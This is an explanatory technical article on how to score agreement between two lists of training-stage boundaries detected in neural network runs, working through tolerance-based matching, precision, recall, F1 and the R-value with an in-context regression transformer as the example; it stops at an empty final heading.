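# Scoring how well two sets of detected training stage boundaries match

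## What a set of stage boundaries is and why two sets are compared

A stage boundary is a training step that separates two stages in the training of a neural network. Each step is a small update to the network's weights. Networks rarely improve evenly during training. A network may pick up one ability quickly, change little for a long stretch, and then pick up another. Several methods find stage boundaries by locating the steps at which something about the network changes, but they often place the boundaries at different steps and do not always find the same number. Scoring how well two sets of boundaries match means expressing their agreement as a number and checking whether chance alone would produce a number as high.

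A training run is the training of a network from initialisation to the last step. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds produce different networks. During a run, researchers save copies of the network at given steps, called checkpoints, and measure some quantity at each one, which gives a curve over training. A detector is one such quantity together with the rule that turns its curve into stage boundaries. A boundary set is the list of boundaries that one detector gives for one run. The list leaves out the run's first and last steps because every division of the run shares them, so counting them would inflate the measured agreement between two sets.

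### From a curve to a list of steps

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and used the local learning coefficient (LLC) alone to divide each run into stages. The LLC estimates how many ways the weights can change slightly without raising the loss, the error that training reduces, with a lower LLC meaning more ways. Near a minimum of the loss, each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the LLC, each in which it rises only with the fourth power adds 1/4, and each in which it stays flat adds nothing. A loss of w₁² + w₂² + w₃² therefore has an LLC of 3/2 at its minimum, and w₁² + w₂² + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 5/4.

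Nobody can do this tally by hand for a real network. Hoogland and colleagues instead start random walks from the weights of a checkpoint, keep the walks close to where they began, and record how far the loss rises on average:

LLC estimate = nβ × (mean loss along the walks − loss at the checkpoint)

Here nβ is a scaling factor. One such estimate per checkpoint gives the LLC curve.

To find the boundaries, they fit a Gaussian process, a flexible smooth curve, through the noisy LLC estimates. They compute its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes less and less as training goes on. Stage boundaries are the checkpoints where this slope is zero, which are the plateaus of the curve. At a peak or a trough, the slope crosses zero and the boundary is easy to find. A plateau halfway up a rise is harder to find, since the slope may come close to zero without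 reaching it. In these cases, they accept a checkpoint if its absolute slope is below a cutoff and is also a local minimum. Without the second condition, several neighbouring checkpoints could all count as boundaries.

Hoogland and colleagues say the result is sensitive to the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of the step or its logarithm, and the cutoff. Once a researcher has fixed these, the procedure needs no further judgement. For a given smooth curve, the slope in log step equals the step number times the ordinary slope, so a peak or trough stays a peak or trough on either axis. The choice of axis can still change the plateaus that depend on the cutoff, because multiplying by the step number makes late slopes look steeper relative to early ones.

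They also repeated both training runs with five seeds. Their language model, with about 3 million parameters and 50,000 training steps, has boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 in the main run. All five seeds showed the same first four stages, but in three of them the last stage divided further, into two additional stages. The curve from the main run shows signs of a similar subdivision, but they draw no conclusion from it because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training. The other network went through the same five stages with all five seeds, with very little variation between seeds.

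Stage boundaries can also be detected without looking for plateaus. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their norms and variances, at every checkpoint for 40 seeds per task. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states. A change of state between consecutive checkpoints can serve as a stage boundary.

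The choice of rule affects the boundaries even when the signal is the same. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies two rules to one curve, the gap in a language model's prediction error between bad and good versions of sentences. One rule looks for a shift in the curve's average. The other chooses the boundaries that minimise the variation inside the segments plus a penalty on the number of boundaries, and one version of it also reacts to changes in spread. A heavier penalty gives fewer boundaries from the same data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) has a simpler example from grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Some runs rise above a threshold of 0.95 and fall below it again much later. The classification of 47 measurements changed depending on whether the rule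 used the first crossing or the current value.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a boundary can be located. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies a standard change-point algorithm to a curve with only 19 checkpoints for Pythia-410M, an openly available language model, and finds one boundary, at step 256. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 128 and 512, so the true change could be well before or after step 256. The same algorithm finds no boundary for the larger Pythia-1.4B, and an empty list is also a valid boundary set.

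### Two boundary sets from one run

The second network of Hoogland and colleagues gives two lists of boundaries short enough to score by hand. It is a transformer with 51,717 parameters that learns in-context linear regression. Each input contains up to eight noisy examples of a hidden linear rule, and the network predicts each example's output from the examples before it. Training took 500,000 steps. The LLC curve has plateaus at about steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000, and these four steps make up set A.

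The network changes in recognisable ways during most of the stages between these boundaries. Up to step 1,000, it learns to ignore the examples and predict zero, which is the best guess without context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learns to use the examples. Over the next two stages, from step 40,000 to 320,000, it keeps improving on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones, and many of its normalisation weights shrink to zero. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the final stage.

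Set B comes from a different signal in the same run, the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its trace and largest eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss bends around the current weights. At first the curvature rises with the LLC. Around step 20,000 it starts to fall while the LLC is still rising, and around step 120,000 it changes direction again.

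| Set | Signal | Stage boundaries (training step) |
|---|---|---|
| A | LLC | 1,000; 40,000; 126,000; 320,000 |
| B | Hessian curvature | about 20,000; about 120,000 |

An explicit rule produced set A, but the steps in set B are approximate values taken from the written description of the curvature curves. Nobody ran the plateau rule on those curves. Hoogland and colleagues judge that the Hessian misses three of the four LLC boundaries.

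Some boundaries in set A are also uncertain. The LLC rises both before and after step 1,000, and it falls both before and after step 126,000, so these two boundaries are plateaus of the kind that can depend on the cutoff. The other two are a peak at 40,000 and a trough at 320,000. The LLC falls by 44.1 in the stage before the trough but rises by only 3.56 afterwards, which is less than the average standard deviation of 4.2 between repeated LLC estimates. The exact position of this last boundary is therefore unreliable.

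There is a mathematical reason to expect the two signals to disagree. The second derivative at the minimum is zero both in a direction where the loss rises with the fourth power of distance and in a completely flat direction, so the Hessian does not distinguish them. The fourth-power direction adds 1/4 to the LLC, while the flat direction adds nothing.

### Checking one detector against another

Researchers can sometimes arrange for the true boundaries of a run to be known, and can then mark a detector's answers right or wrong. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tests three change-point methods on networks whose learned representations start to get worse at a known point in training. Even the best combinations of signal and method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the onset in 9 of 26 declines. They also raised alarms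 in some runs that had no decline.

Most runs have no such answer key, and it is not clear that a single correct list exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that a change in behaviour and the internal change behind it need not happen together. A mechanism can form gradually while the ability it supports appears suddenly. The survey also treats it as an open question which transitions in behaviour reflect genuine internal changes. The remaining option is to check one detector against another. If two detectors that rely on different signals put their boundaries at the same steps, that is some evidence that the boundaries come from the run itself rather than from one signal or one smoothing setting.

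Two lists of stage boundaries can be compared in two ways. In a reference-based comparison, one list is the reference and the other is tested against it. A reference boundary with no partner is a miss, and a tested boundary with no partner is a false alarm, so swapping the lists turns misses into false alarms and vice versa. In a symmetric comparison, swapping the lists doesn't change the result. It measures how far apart the lists are without counting the differences as errors in either one.

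The verdict on the Hessian is reference-based, with the LLC boundaries as the reference set. If the Hessian boundaries were the reference set instead, the turn at about step 20,000 would be a candidate for a boundary the LLC missed. Two other measurements reported by Hoogland and colleagues change course nearby, at about step 23,000, when the network stops getting better at refining its predictions from the later examples in a context and its recovery on moderately unusual inputs ends. These changes don't establish that step 20,000 is a real stage boundary, but they show why a list shouldn't be assumed true just because it is called the reference set.

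It makes sense to treat one set as the reference when it has independent support, such as an experiment that fixed when a change began. If there is no reason to trust one detector over the other, a symmetric comparison avoids assuming that either set is correct.

### What a score has to handle

Any usable score has to cope with unequal numbers of boundaries, with small offsets, and with agreement by luck.

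Set A has four boundaries and set B has two, so if each boundary can have only one match, at least two in set A must go unmatched. Comparing the lists position by position would be meaningless, since it would pair step 1,000 with 20,000 and step 40,000 with 120,000. The number of boundaries can also differ between seeds when the detector is the same. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder), some runs went directly from the initial state to the final one, while others passed through one or two states in between, giving one, two or three boundaries for the same task.

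Requiring boundaries to be exactly equal is too strict, even when both sets describe the same run. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studies the language model from the earlier work and ends two stages at steps 9,000 and 17,500, where the original division ended them at 8,500 and 17,000. Elsewhere the paper still gives 8,500 for the first. A score that treated 8,500 and 9,000 as unrelated would count this small difference as a complete mismatch. In the regression run, 100 of the 190 checkpoints are spaced evenly across training, roughly one every 5,000 steps, and the other 90 are spaced logarithmically, so they are concentrated early in training. The gap between 120,000 in set B and 126,000 in set A is little more than one interval of the even grid.

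The size of an offset also depends on whether distance is measured in steps or as a ratio. Step 20,000 is 19,000 steps from the boundary at 1,000 and 20,000 steps from the one at 40,000, so the boundary at 1,000 is slightly closer in steps. The boundary at 40,000 is much closer by ratio, because 20,000 is half of 40,000 but twenty times 1,000.

Chance matches are harder to detect because they look the same as real ones. A detector that marked every checkpoint as a boundary would have a match for everything in any other list. With less extreme detectors, unrelated boundaries still land close together more often as the lists get longer and the score allows larger offsets. A researcher who adjusts the smoothing while looking at the other list can also move boundaries towards it unintentionally. Barez and colleagues note that the evidence for LLC transitions is largely retrospective, with researchers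 matching transitions to known events only after training ends. The closeness of 120,000 and 126,000 might reflect a real change in the network, or it might be chance, since two boundaries placed at random in the same run as four others will fairly often produce a pair that close.

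## Pairing boundaries within a tolerance

Many agreement scores start by deciding which boundaries in the two sets count as the same. A boundary a from set A can be matched with a boundary b from set B if they are at most M steps apart (|a − b| ≤ M), where M is the tolerance. Each boundary can have only one match. The goal is to find the largest possible number of matches under these two rules.

Before boundaries can be paired, both detectors have to report them in the same way. Yu, in *Comparing and Evaluating Changepoint Methods with ggchangepoint*, describes a software package for comparing detectors and notes that some report the last point of the old segment while others report the first point of the new one. These conventions differ by one point in an ordinary time series, but in a training run they differ by a whole checkpoint interval, which late in the regression run is about 5,000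 steps.

### Why each boundary counts only once

Without the second rule, one boundary could match several boundaries in the other set. In an example from Yu, the true change is at 150, a detector reports changes at 148, 150 and 152, and the tolerance M is 5. All three detections are within the tolerance, but the one-to-one rule counts one as a match and the other two as false alarms.

The same thing happens in the regression run. With M = 20,000, the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 in set A are both close enough to match the boundary at 20,000 in set B. If every boundary with a neighbour in the other set counted as matched, set A would have three matched boundaries and set B would have two. The one-to-one rule gives two matches for either set.

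The rule was used earlier in image segmentation. In *Learning to detect natural image boundaries*, Martin, Fowlkes and Malik (2004) trained a detector to find object boundaries in photographs and compared its output with outlines drawn by people. The comparison needed a tolerance because even the human outlines contained small position errors. An earlier scoring method had a tolerance but let several detections count for one boundary. Martin and colleagues argued that counting hits, misses and false alarms reliably requires explicitly pairing machine pixels with human pixels.

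*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) uses a simple version for time series. It counts a simulated change as found if a detection falls within 10 points of it. If two detections fall in that window, one is correct and the other false. The simulated changes are at least 30 points apart, so the windows never overlap, and the number of changes found is the number of windows that contain a detection. Counting windows this way works for set A as long as M is below 19,500, half the smallest gap between A's boundaries. At M = 20,000, the windows around 1,000 and 40,000 overlap, and the boundary at 20,000 falls inside both.

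van den Burg and Williams (2022), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, drew on both of these works when they tested 14 algorithms on 37 time series annotated by people. The one-to-one rule is easy to apply only halfway, though. Chatterjee, Bopardikar and colleagues (2022), in *MOSPAT*, a system for choosing detectors automatically, count matches one-to-one but define a false alarm as a detection outside every window. With detections at 148, 150 and 152 around a change at 150, that gives one match and no false alarms, so two of the three detections disappear from the count.

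### Finding the largest number of matches

Van den Burg and Williams's definition does not specify how to choose a boundary's partner when several are available. Choosing the nearest one can lose matches. Let A = {10, 14}, B = {7, 12} and M = 3. If we go through A in order, we pair 10 with 12, which is 2 away, rather than with 7, which is 3 away. This leaves 14 without a partner, because 7 is too far away. We get one match, although pairing 10 with 7 and 14 with 12 would have given two.

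Starting with the closest pair overall doesn't solve the problem. If A is {10, 15} instead, the closest pair is 10 with 12, and choosing it leaves 7 and 15 without partners, although matching 10 with 7 and 15 with 12 would have given two matches.

A sweep from left to right always finds the maximum:

1. Sort both sets and start with the smallest boundary in each, a and b.
2. If |a − b| ≤ M, record a match and move to the next boundary in both sets.
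3. Otherwise, discard the smaller of the two and move to the next boundary in its set.
4. Stop when either set runs out.

In the first example, the sweep matches 10 with 7 and then 14 with 12. Yu gives an equivalent rule that goes through the detections in increasing order and matches each one to the earliest unmatched true change within the tolerance.

The sweep discards only boundaries that can no longer be matched. If a is more than M below b, it is also more than M below every later boundary in B. The same holds with the sets swapped.

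Recording a match never costs anything either. Suppose a and b are the first remaining boundaries and lie within the tolerance, but some best possible pairing does not put them together. There are three cases:

- It leaves both a and b unmatched. Then adding the pair would give one more match, so the pairing was not the best possible.
- It uses only one of them, say a with a later boundary b′. Then a can switch to b and the count stays the same.
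- It pairs a with a later b′, and b with a later a′. Then the four can swap partners, giving a with b and a′ with b′. The second of these pairs is allowed because a′ − b′ ≤ a′ − b ≤ M and b′ − a′ ≤ b′ − a ≤ M.

So at least one best pairing includes the match the sweep records, and the same argument applies to the remaining boundaries.

The sweep finds the largest number of matches but not necessarily the closest ones. If the first boundary in set B were at 20,800, it would be nearer to 40,000 than to 1,000, but with M = 20,000 the sweep would still pair it with 1,000. This doesn't change the count, but it can change the average distance within pairs and which boundaries are reported as corresponding.

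Martin and colleagues gave each possible pair of pixels a cost proportional to the distance between them and found the assignment with the lowest total cost. They ruled out pairs beyond the tolerance and gave unmatched pixels stand-in partners that cost more than any real pair. Using this method to count matches requires a larger penalty for unmatched points. For A = {10, 15}, B = {7, 12} and M = 3, the two available matches cost 3 + 3 = 6, while the single closest pair costs 2 before penalties. The lowest-cost solution keeps both matches only if losing one adds a penalty of more than 4.

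### Choosing the tolerance

**A fixed number of samples** is the simplest tolerance. Killick and colleagues used 10, and van den Burg and Williams used 5. In *CHASM*, a method for detecting changes as the data arrive, Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) allowed 200 readings on either side for recordings of human movement. At 100 readings per second, this is two seconds, which is easier to judge than a number of samples. In a training run, a fixed number of checkpoints can cover different numbers of steps. Two cover about 10,000 steps late in the regression run and far fewer near step 1,000.

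A tolerance set as **a share of the run** scales with the length of training. Martin and colleagues similarly set theirs for images at 1% of the diagonal, or 2.88 pixels. In the regression run, 1% is 5,000 steps, and sets A and B have no matches because their closest boundaries are 6,000 steps apart. In the language model's run of 50,000 steps, 1% is 500 steps, which is just enough to match the boundaries at 8,500 and 17,000 with their later published versions at 9,000 and 17,500.

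The weakness of setting the tolerance as a share of total training steps is that it then depends on when training stopped. If the regression run had continued to a million steps, a 1% tolerance would be 10,000 steps, and the boundaries at 120,000 and 126,000 would match even though neither had moved.

**A multiplicative factor** allows two boundaries to be paired if the later step is at most a fixed multiple of the earlier one. With a factor of 2, a boundary at 1,000 can be paired with any boundary from 500 to 2,000, and one at 40,000 with any from 20,000 to 80,000. The sweep works unchanged on the logarithms of the steps, with log 2 as the tolerance. This suits a detector like the LLC rule, which computes slopes against the logarithm of the step, but it is very lenient late in training. The window around 320,000 starts at 160,000 and extends past the end of the run. Together with the windows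 around 40,000 and 126,000, it covers every step from 20,000 onwards, so any single boundary in that range could be paired.

The tolerance M can be based on the detectors' localisation error. If each detector can misplace a boundary by up to 5,000 steps, the same underlying change can produce two boundaries 10,000 steps apart, so M should be 10,000. For the regression run, this is a rough lower estimate late in training, because it allows each detector an error of one checkpoint interval and nothing for smoothing or noise.

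A better estimate comes from rerunning the detector under small disturbances and recording how far its boundaries move. Yu describes a general version that fits the detector once, shuffles the leftover noise within each segment, and reruns the detector on each shuffled copy. For the LLC, Hoogland and colleagues used the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother. They found that fresh noise makes a barely noticeable difference except towards the end of training, so a test of the boundary at 320,000 should repeat the LLC estimates with fresh noise as well as change the smoothing.

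If each boundary has its own tolerance, the sweep can miss matches. Suppose A contains 10 with a tolerance of 8 and 11 with a tolerance of 1, and B = {11, 17}. The sweep pairs 10 with 11 and leaves the 11 in A unmatched, but pairing 10 with 17 and 11 with 11 gives two matches. The proof of the sweep relies on a single tolerance M, so this case needs a general assignment method.

### Windows that are wider on one side

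Early and late boundaries should sometimes count differently. A detector that processes data as they arrive cannot react to a change before it happens, so an early alarm is false however close it is to the change. For their simulated series of 400 points, Khamesi and colleagues accepted detections from the change itself to 50 points after it. A one-sided window can also suit training runs if one detector averages over past checkpoints and so lags, or if the hypothesis is that one kind of change comes first.

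If b may lie up to L before a and up to R after it, subtracting (R − L)/2 from every boundary in B makes the window symmetric, with tolerance M = (L + R)/2. For the window from 0 to 50, the shift and the tolerance are both 25.

The direction of the tolerance window can change the result a great deal. If boundaries in set B may come up to 20,000 steps before those in set A but not after them, there are two matches: B's 20,000 with A's 40,000, and B's 120,000 with A's 126,000. If B's boundaries may only come after A's, the only match is B's 20,000 with A's 1,000. A one-sided window therefore needs a justification that doesn't come from the boundaries themselves.

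### Matches plotted against the tolerance

With symmetric windows, the regression run gives these counts:

| Tolerance | Matched boundaries (A with B) | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| ±10,000 steps | 126,000 with 120,000 | 1 |
| ±20,000 steps | 1,000 with 20,000; 126,000 with 120,000 | 2 |
| Factor of 2 | 40,000 with 20,000; 126,000 with 120,000 | 2 |

The last two rows have the same count but pair the curvature turn at 20,000 with different LLC boundaries. With a factor of 2, the match is also exactly at the limit of the tolerance, so it would disappear if the turn were at 19,900. Even a tiny rounding error in the logarithms can push the pair outside the tolerance.

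A plot of the number of matches against M makes this kind of fragility easy to see. For the regression run, the count is 0 until M reaches 6,000, then 1 until M reaches 19,000, and 2 from there on, which is the maximum because set B has only two boundaries. If the tolerance is a ratio instead, the first match appears at a factor of 1.05 and the second at 2. The count never falls as the tolerance grows, because any pairing allowed at one tolerance is also allowed at a larger one. It can rise only when M equals the distance between a boundary in A and a boundary in B, so the eight such distances here are enough to draw the whole curve.

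If the count stays flat over a long range around the chosen M, the exact choice hardly matters. 10,000 is in the middle of such a range, while 20,000 is just past a jump. Martin and colleagues plotted their score against the tolerance for the same purpose. A detector accurate to within one pixel would have had a flat curve. Their detectors' curves rose more steeply than the human curve, which showed that the detectors placed boundaries less precisely than people did.

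The plot also makes it easy to choose M to improve the score. Anyone who has seen the distances can set M at 19,000 and report that both Hessian boundaries have a match, and a larger M also makes chance matches more likely. Researchers should therefore fix M before comparing the two sets, preferably from the detectors' localisation error, and show the full curve next to the result. Killick and colleagues reported that other tolerances gave qualitatively similar results, which is a useful check on a value already chosen. If the best value is instead picked from the curve afterwards, any test against chance has to correct for the number of tolerances tried.

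## Precision, recall and F1 from the matches

Two matches are a perfect result for two lists of two boundaries and a poor one for two lists of twenty. Precision and recall put the number of matches in proportion to the length of each list. Let set A be the reference set, with nA boundaries, and set B the scored set, with nB boundaries. If the one-to-one rule gives m matches, then

precision = m / nB

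recall = m / nA

Precision is the share of scored boundaries matched to a reference boundary, so every false alarm lowers it. Recall is the share of reference boundaries matched to a scored boundary, so every miss lowers it.

Accuracy, the share of checkpoints that both sets classify the same way, would be nearly useless because boundaries are rare. Set A marks only four of the regression run's 190 checkpoints, so a detector that never reported a boundary would still match set A on the other 186, an accuracy of 98%.

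### Combining precision and recall

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a detector can't make up for very low precision with perfect recall. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detection methods on measurements of how fast large software systems run. One method, at its default settings, flagged most points as changes and had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.03. Its F1 was 0.05, while an ordinary average of the two would be about 0.5.

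Putting the definitions of precision and recall into the formula simplifies it a lot. The numerator becomes 2m²/(nA × nB) and the denominator becomes m(nA + nB)/(nA × nB), so

F1 = 2m / (nA + nB)

This expression is symmetric in the two lists, so swapping them exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. The short form also gives 0 when there are no matches, whereas the original formula would divide zero by zero.

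With the LLC boundaries (set A) as the reference and the Hessian boundaries (set B) as the scored set, the regression run gives:

| Tolerance | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5,000 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ±10,000 steps | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| ±20,000 steps | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The recall of 1/4 at ±10,000 steps agrees with Hoogland and colleagues, who concluded that the Hessian misses three of the four LLC boundaries. At ±20,000 steps, it would miss only two. If the Hessian boundaries were the reference instead, the LLC would have a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1/2 at ±10,000 steps, and F1 would still be 1/3.

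These two lists can't reach an F1 above 2/3 at any tolerance. There can't be more matches than boundaries in the shorter list, so F1 is at most twice the length of the shorter list divided by nA + nB, here 4/6. A low F1 can therefore mean that the boundaries are in different places, or just that one detector reports more of them. Precision and recall help to separate these cases, so it's worth publishing all three numbers. At ±20,000 steps, precision is 1, so the whole shortfall comes from the LLC's two extra boundaries.

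F1 also weights false alarms and misses equally, which isn't always what people want. Costa and colleagues note that engineers at the database company MongoDB deliberately accept more false alarms, because missing a slowdown costs them more than checking an alert. The general form, Fβ, gives recall more weight when β is above 1. In terms of matches it is

Fβ = (1 + β²)m / (β² × nA + nB)

Of the Fβ scores, only F1 (β = 1) stays the same when the two sets of boundaries are swapped. With β = 2 and a tolerance of 10,000 steps, the Hessian boundaries score 0.28 against the LLC boundaries, and the reverse comparison gives 0.42.

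### Scoring against several references

In their benchmark, van den Burg and Williams had to score methods against references that disagree. The benchmark has 37 time series, 33 with one variable and four with several, on subjects including oil prices, national economies and the effects of a British seat-belt law. Eight data scientists and machine learning researchers marked the changes, five to each series. The annotation tool hid each series' name, dates and values so that nobody could mark a financial crisis from memory. Van den Burg and Williams then scored the 14 methods with M = 5 data points.

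They didn't merge the five lists into one official answer. Let T₁ to T_K be the lists from K annotators, T* the union of those lists, and X the list from the method being tested. Then

precision = matches between X and T* / length of X

recall = average over k of (matches between X and T_k / length of T_k)

A detection counts as a false alarm only if no annotator marked a change nearby. Recall is computed separately for each annotator and then averaged, so an annotator who marked ten changes has no more influence than one who marked two. Pooling the matches and list lengths before dividing would favor methods that agree with whoever marked the most changes.

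The same formulas work for scoring one detector against several others, each of which takes the place of an annotator. In the regression run, suppose a second reference list, alongside the four LLC boundaries, contains only step 23,000, where two measurements of the network's behaviour change course. At ±10,000 steps, the Hessian boundary at 20,000 matches 23,000 and the one at 120,000 still matches 126,000, so precision is 1. Recall is 1/4 against the LLC and 1 against the new list, which averages to 5/8. F1 is 0.77, up from 0.33 against the LLC alone. Pooled recall would have been 2/5.

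That is a large jump for one extra reference boundary, and it points to a weakness in applying the method to detectors. The annotators all looked at the same curve with the same instructions, but detectors measure different things, and their false alarms go into the union along with their correct boundaries. Adding a detector can therefore raise precision but never lower it, and a very noisy one would match almost any boundary being scored. Averaging recall has a different problem, because the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian would count as two separate references even though they measure much the same thing.

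The union also weakens the one-to-one rule. If three annotators place the same change at 148, 150 and 152, the union contains three boundaries. A method that reports all three then has a precision of 1, although its precision against any single annotator would be 1/3. Merging nearby reference boundaries before computing precision would avoid this.

Van den Burg and Williams also used these formulas to score each annotator against the other four, and the median F1 was about 0.9. Scores this high can occur even when annotators disagree about many changes. Costa and colleagues got a mean F1 of 0.87 on 1,154 series with five annotators each, but of the 5,815 distinct changes that at least one person marked, only 3,286 were marked by at least two people and only 618 by all five. A group of detectors could likewise score well one against the rest while agreeing unanimously on very few boundaries.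 Reports should therefore give the number of detectors that found each boundary alongside the score.

### Empty lists and the added first boundary

Precision is 0/0 if a method finds no changes, and recall against an annotator is 0/0 if that annotator marks none. Van den Burg and Williams avoid both cases by adding a trivial change at the first time step to every list. This fits their definition of a change as the first point of a new segment, because the first segment starts at that step.

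It does alter the scores. The two added boundaries always match each other, so for two lists

F1 with the added boundary = 2(m + 1) / (nA + nB + 2)

The effect is large for short lists. In the regression run, it raises F1 from 0 to 1/4 at ±5,000 steps, where nothing matches, from 1/3 to 1/2 at ±10,000 steps, and from 2/3 to 3/4 at ±20,000 steps. For lists ten times as long, with 40 and 20 boundaries and ten matches, F1 would rise only from 0.33 to 0.35.

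The added boundary helps an empty list most. It is the list's only boundary and always matches, so the precision is 1 and the F1 is 2/(nA + 2). That is 1/3 against the four LLC boundaries and 2/3 against a reference with a single boundary.

Van den Burg and Williams included a baseline called ZERO, which always reports that there are no changes. In their series of 100 yearly measurements from the Nile, three annotators marked one change and two marked none. ZERO's recall is 1/2 for each of the three and 1 for each of the two, which averages 0.7. Its precision is 1, so its F1 is 0.82. Nine of the 14 methods scored 1.0 on this series at their default settings, so finding the change added only 0.18 to F1.

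Across all single-variable series, ZERO had an average F1 of 0.645 and an average covering of 0.566 (covering measures how well the stages themselves overlap). Binary segmentation, which splits the series in two and then splits the parts again, scored highest at default settings, with an F1 of 0.698. Only three other methods beat ZERO on F1. Van den Burg and Williams ranked the methods on each series and tested the differences between pairs of methods, correcting for the number of comparisons. No method at its default settings was significantly better than ZERO on either score.

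Van den Burg and Williams attribute this to the small number of changes per series and the many false alarms that most methods raise. The added boundary must also have helped, since without it ZERO would have no matches on any series where every annotator marked a change. The result shows that a method that detects nothing can get an F1 of 0.65, but it doesn't prove that the other methods are worthless. With about thirty series, a modest advantage can easily fail to reach significance, and when van den Burg and Williams used the annotations to pick the best settings for each series, the top F1 rose to 0.886 and some methods did beat ZERO significantly.

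A newer benchmark shows how much ZERO's score depends on the number of changes marked. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) used the same formulas, tolerance and added boundary on 174 series marked by eleven Mozilla engineers. Its no-change baseline had a precision of 1.000, recall of 0.268 and F1 of 0.407. The engineers marked an average of 6.3 changes per series, compared with about 2.3 in the earlier benchmark, so the guaranteed match at the added boundary was a smaller part of the total. Besbes and colleagues explain the baseline's recall by the 25.9% of series in which at least one annotator saw no change. This is only part of the reason, because under their formula an annotator who marked three changes still gives the baseline a recall of 1/4.

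Counting the first step as a boundary can change the score a lot, because training runs usually have only a few boundaries. The simplest solution is to leave the first step out and use F1 = 2m/(nA + nB), which is defined unless both lists are empty. In that case the detectors agree completely, so F1 can be set to 1. Anyone who counts the first step should also report the score of an empty list.

### Extra boundaries and the R-value

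Adding boundaries to the scored set can never reduce the number of matches, so recall can only rise or stay the same. Precision usually falls. Whether F1 rises depends on how many of the new boundaries find partners. If k extra boundaries bring g extra matches, the new F1 is 2(m + g)/(nA + nB + k), which is higher than the old one exactly when

g / k > F1 / 2

So a detector with a low F1 can raise it by adding boundaries that are fairly unlikely to match. At ±10,000 steps the Hessian's F1 is 1/3, and an extra boundary raises it on average if the chance of a new match is more than 1 in 6. The windows around the three unmatched LLC boundaries cover 51,000 of the 500,000 steps, about 10%, so a boundary at a random step would lower F1 on average.

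Boundaries are much more crowded in speech. *An Improved Speech Segmentation Quality Measure* (Räsänen, Laine and Altosaar, 2009) studies programs that divide recordings into individual speech sounds, which occur about ten times per second. In TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech, windows of ±20 milliseconds around the true boundaries cover 45% of the time, and windows of ±35 milliseconds cover 68%. A weak program with precision and recall both at 0.3 leaves roughly 30% of the recording inside ±20 millisecond windows around boundaries it missed. A random extra boundary therefore has about a 30% chance of making a new match, and it needs only a 15% chance to raise F1. When Räsänen and colleagues inserted boundaries at random, the hit rate (recall as a percentage) rose with the number of boundaries. The hit rates of published algorithms didn't appear to rise any faster as they reported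 more boundaries, so some of the field's apparent progress probably came from reporting more boundaries.

Their response was the R-value, which punishes extra boundaries more heavily. It starts from two numbers, recall and the over-segmentation s = nB/nA − 1, which is 0 when the lists are equally long and 1 when the scored list is twice as long as the reference. The ideal result has a recall of 1 and s = 0. The R-value combines two distances:

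r₁ = √((1 − recall)² + s²)

r₂ = |recall − 1 − s| / √2

R = 1 − (r₁ + r₂) / 2

r₁ is the distance from the actual result to the ideal one, and r₂ is the distance from the actual result to the line on which every scored boundary has a match. Substituting the definitions gives r₂ = (nB − m)/(nA√2), so r₂ is proportional to the number of false alarms divided by the number of reference boundaries. Extra unmatched boundaries increase r₂, and they also increase r₁ once the scored list is longer than the reference.

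Evenly spaced boundaries, chosen without any information about the run, show the difference. With a tolerance of 10,000 steps, a boundary every 20,000 steps from 10,000 to 490,000 puts every step of the run within the tolerance of a boundary. With a tolerance of 20,000 steps, twelve boundaries spaced 40,000 steps apart, starting at step 20,000, match all of set A.

| Scored list | Tolerance | Precision | Recall | F1 | R-value |
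|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian, 2 boundaries | ±10,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Evenly spaced, 25 boundaries | ±10,000 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.28 | −3.48 |
| Hessian, 2 boundaries | ±20,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Evenly spaced, 12 boundaries | ±20,000 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| Empty list | any | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

On F1, the evenly spaced lists come close to the Hessian. The R-value puts them far below it, and it has no lower limit.

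The R-value isn't a good general replacement for F1, though. An empty list scores 0.29 against any reference. At ±5,000 steps, where neither Hessian boundary has a match, the Hessian list scores 0.26, which is lower than an empty list. The R-value also depends on which list is the reference. If the LLC and Hessian lists swap roles at ±10,000 steps, it drops from 0.46 to −0.09, because the LLC list is then twice as long as its reference. This asymmetry makes sense when the reference is a trusted transcription of speech, but not when it is another detector's output. The formula also doesn't account for how much of the run the tolerance windows cover, so a high R-value doesn't rule out chance matches.

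### How 2026 benchmarks use the scores

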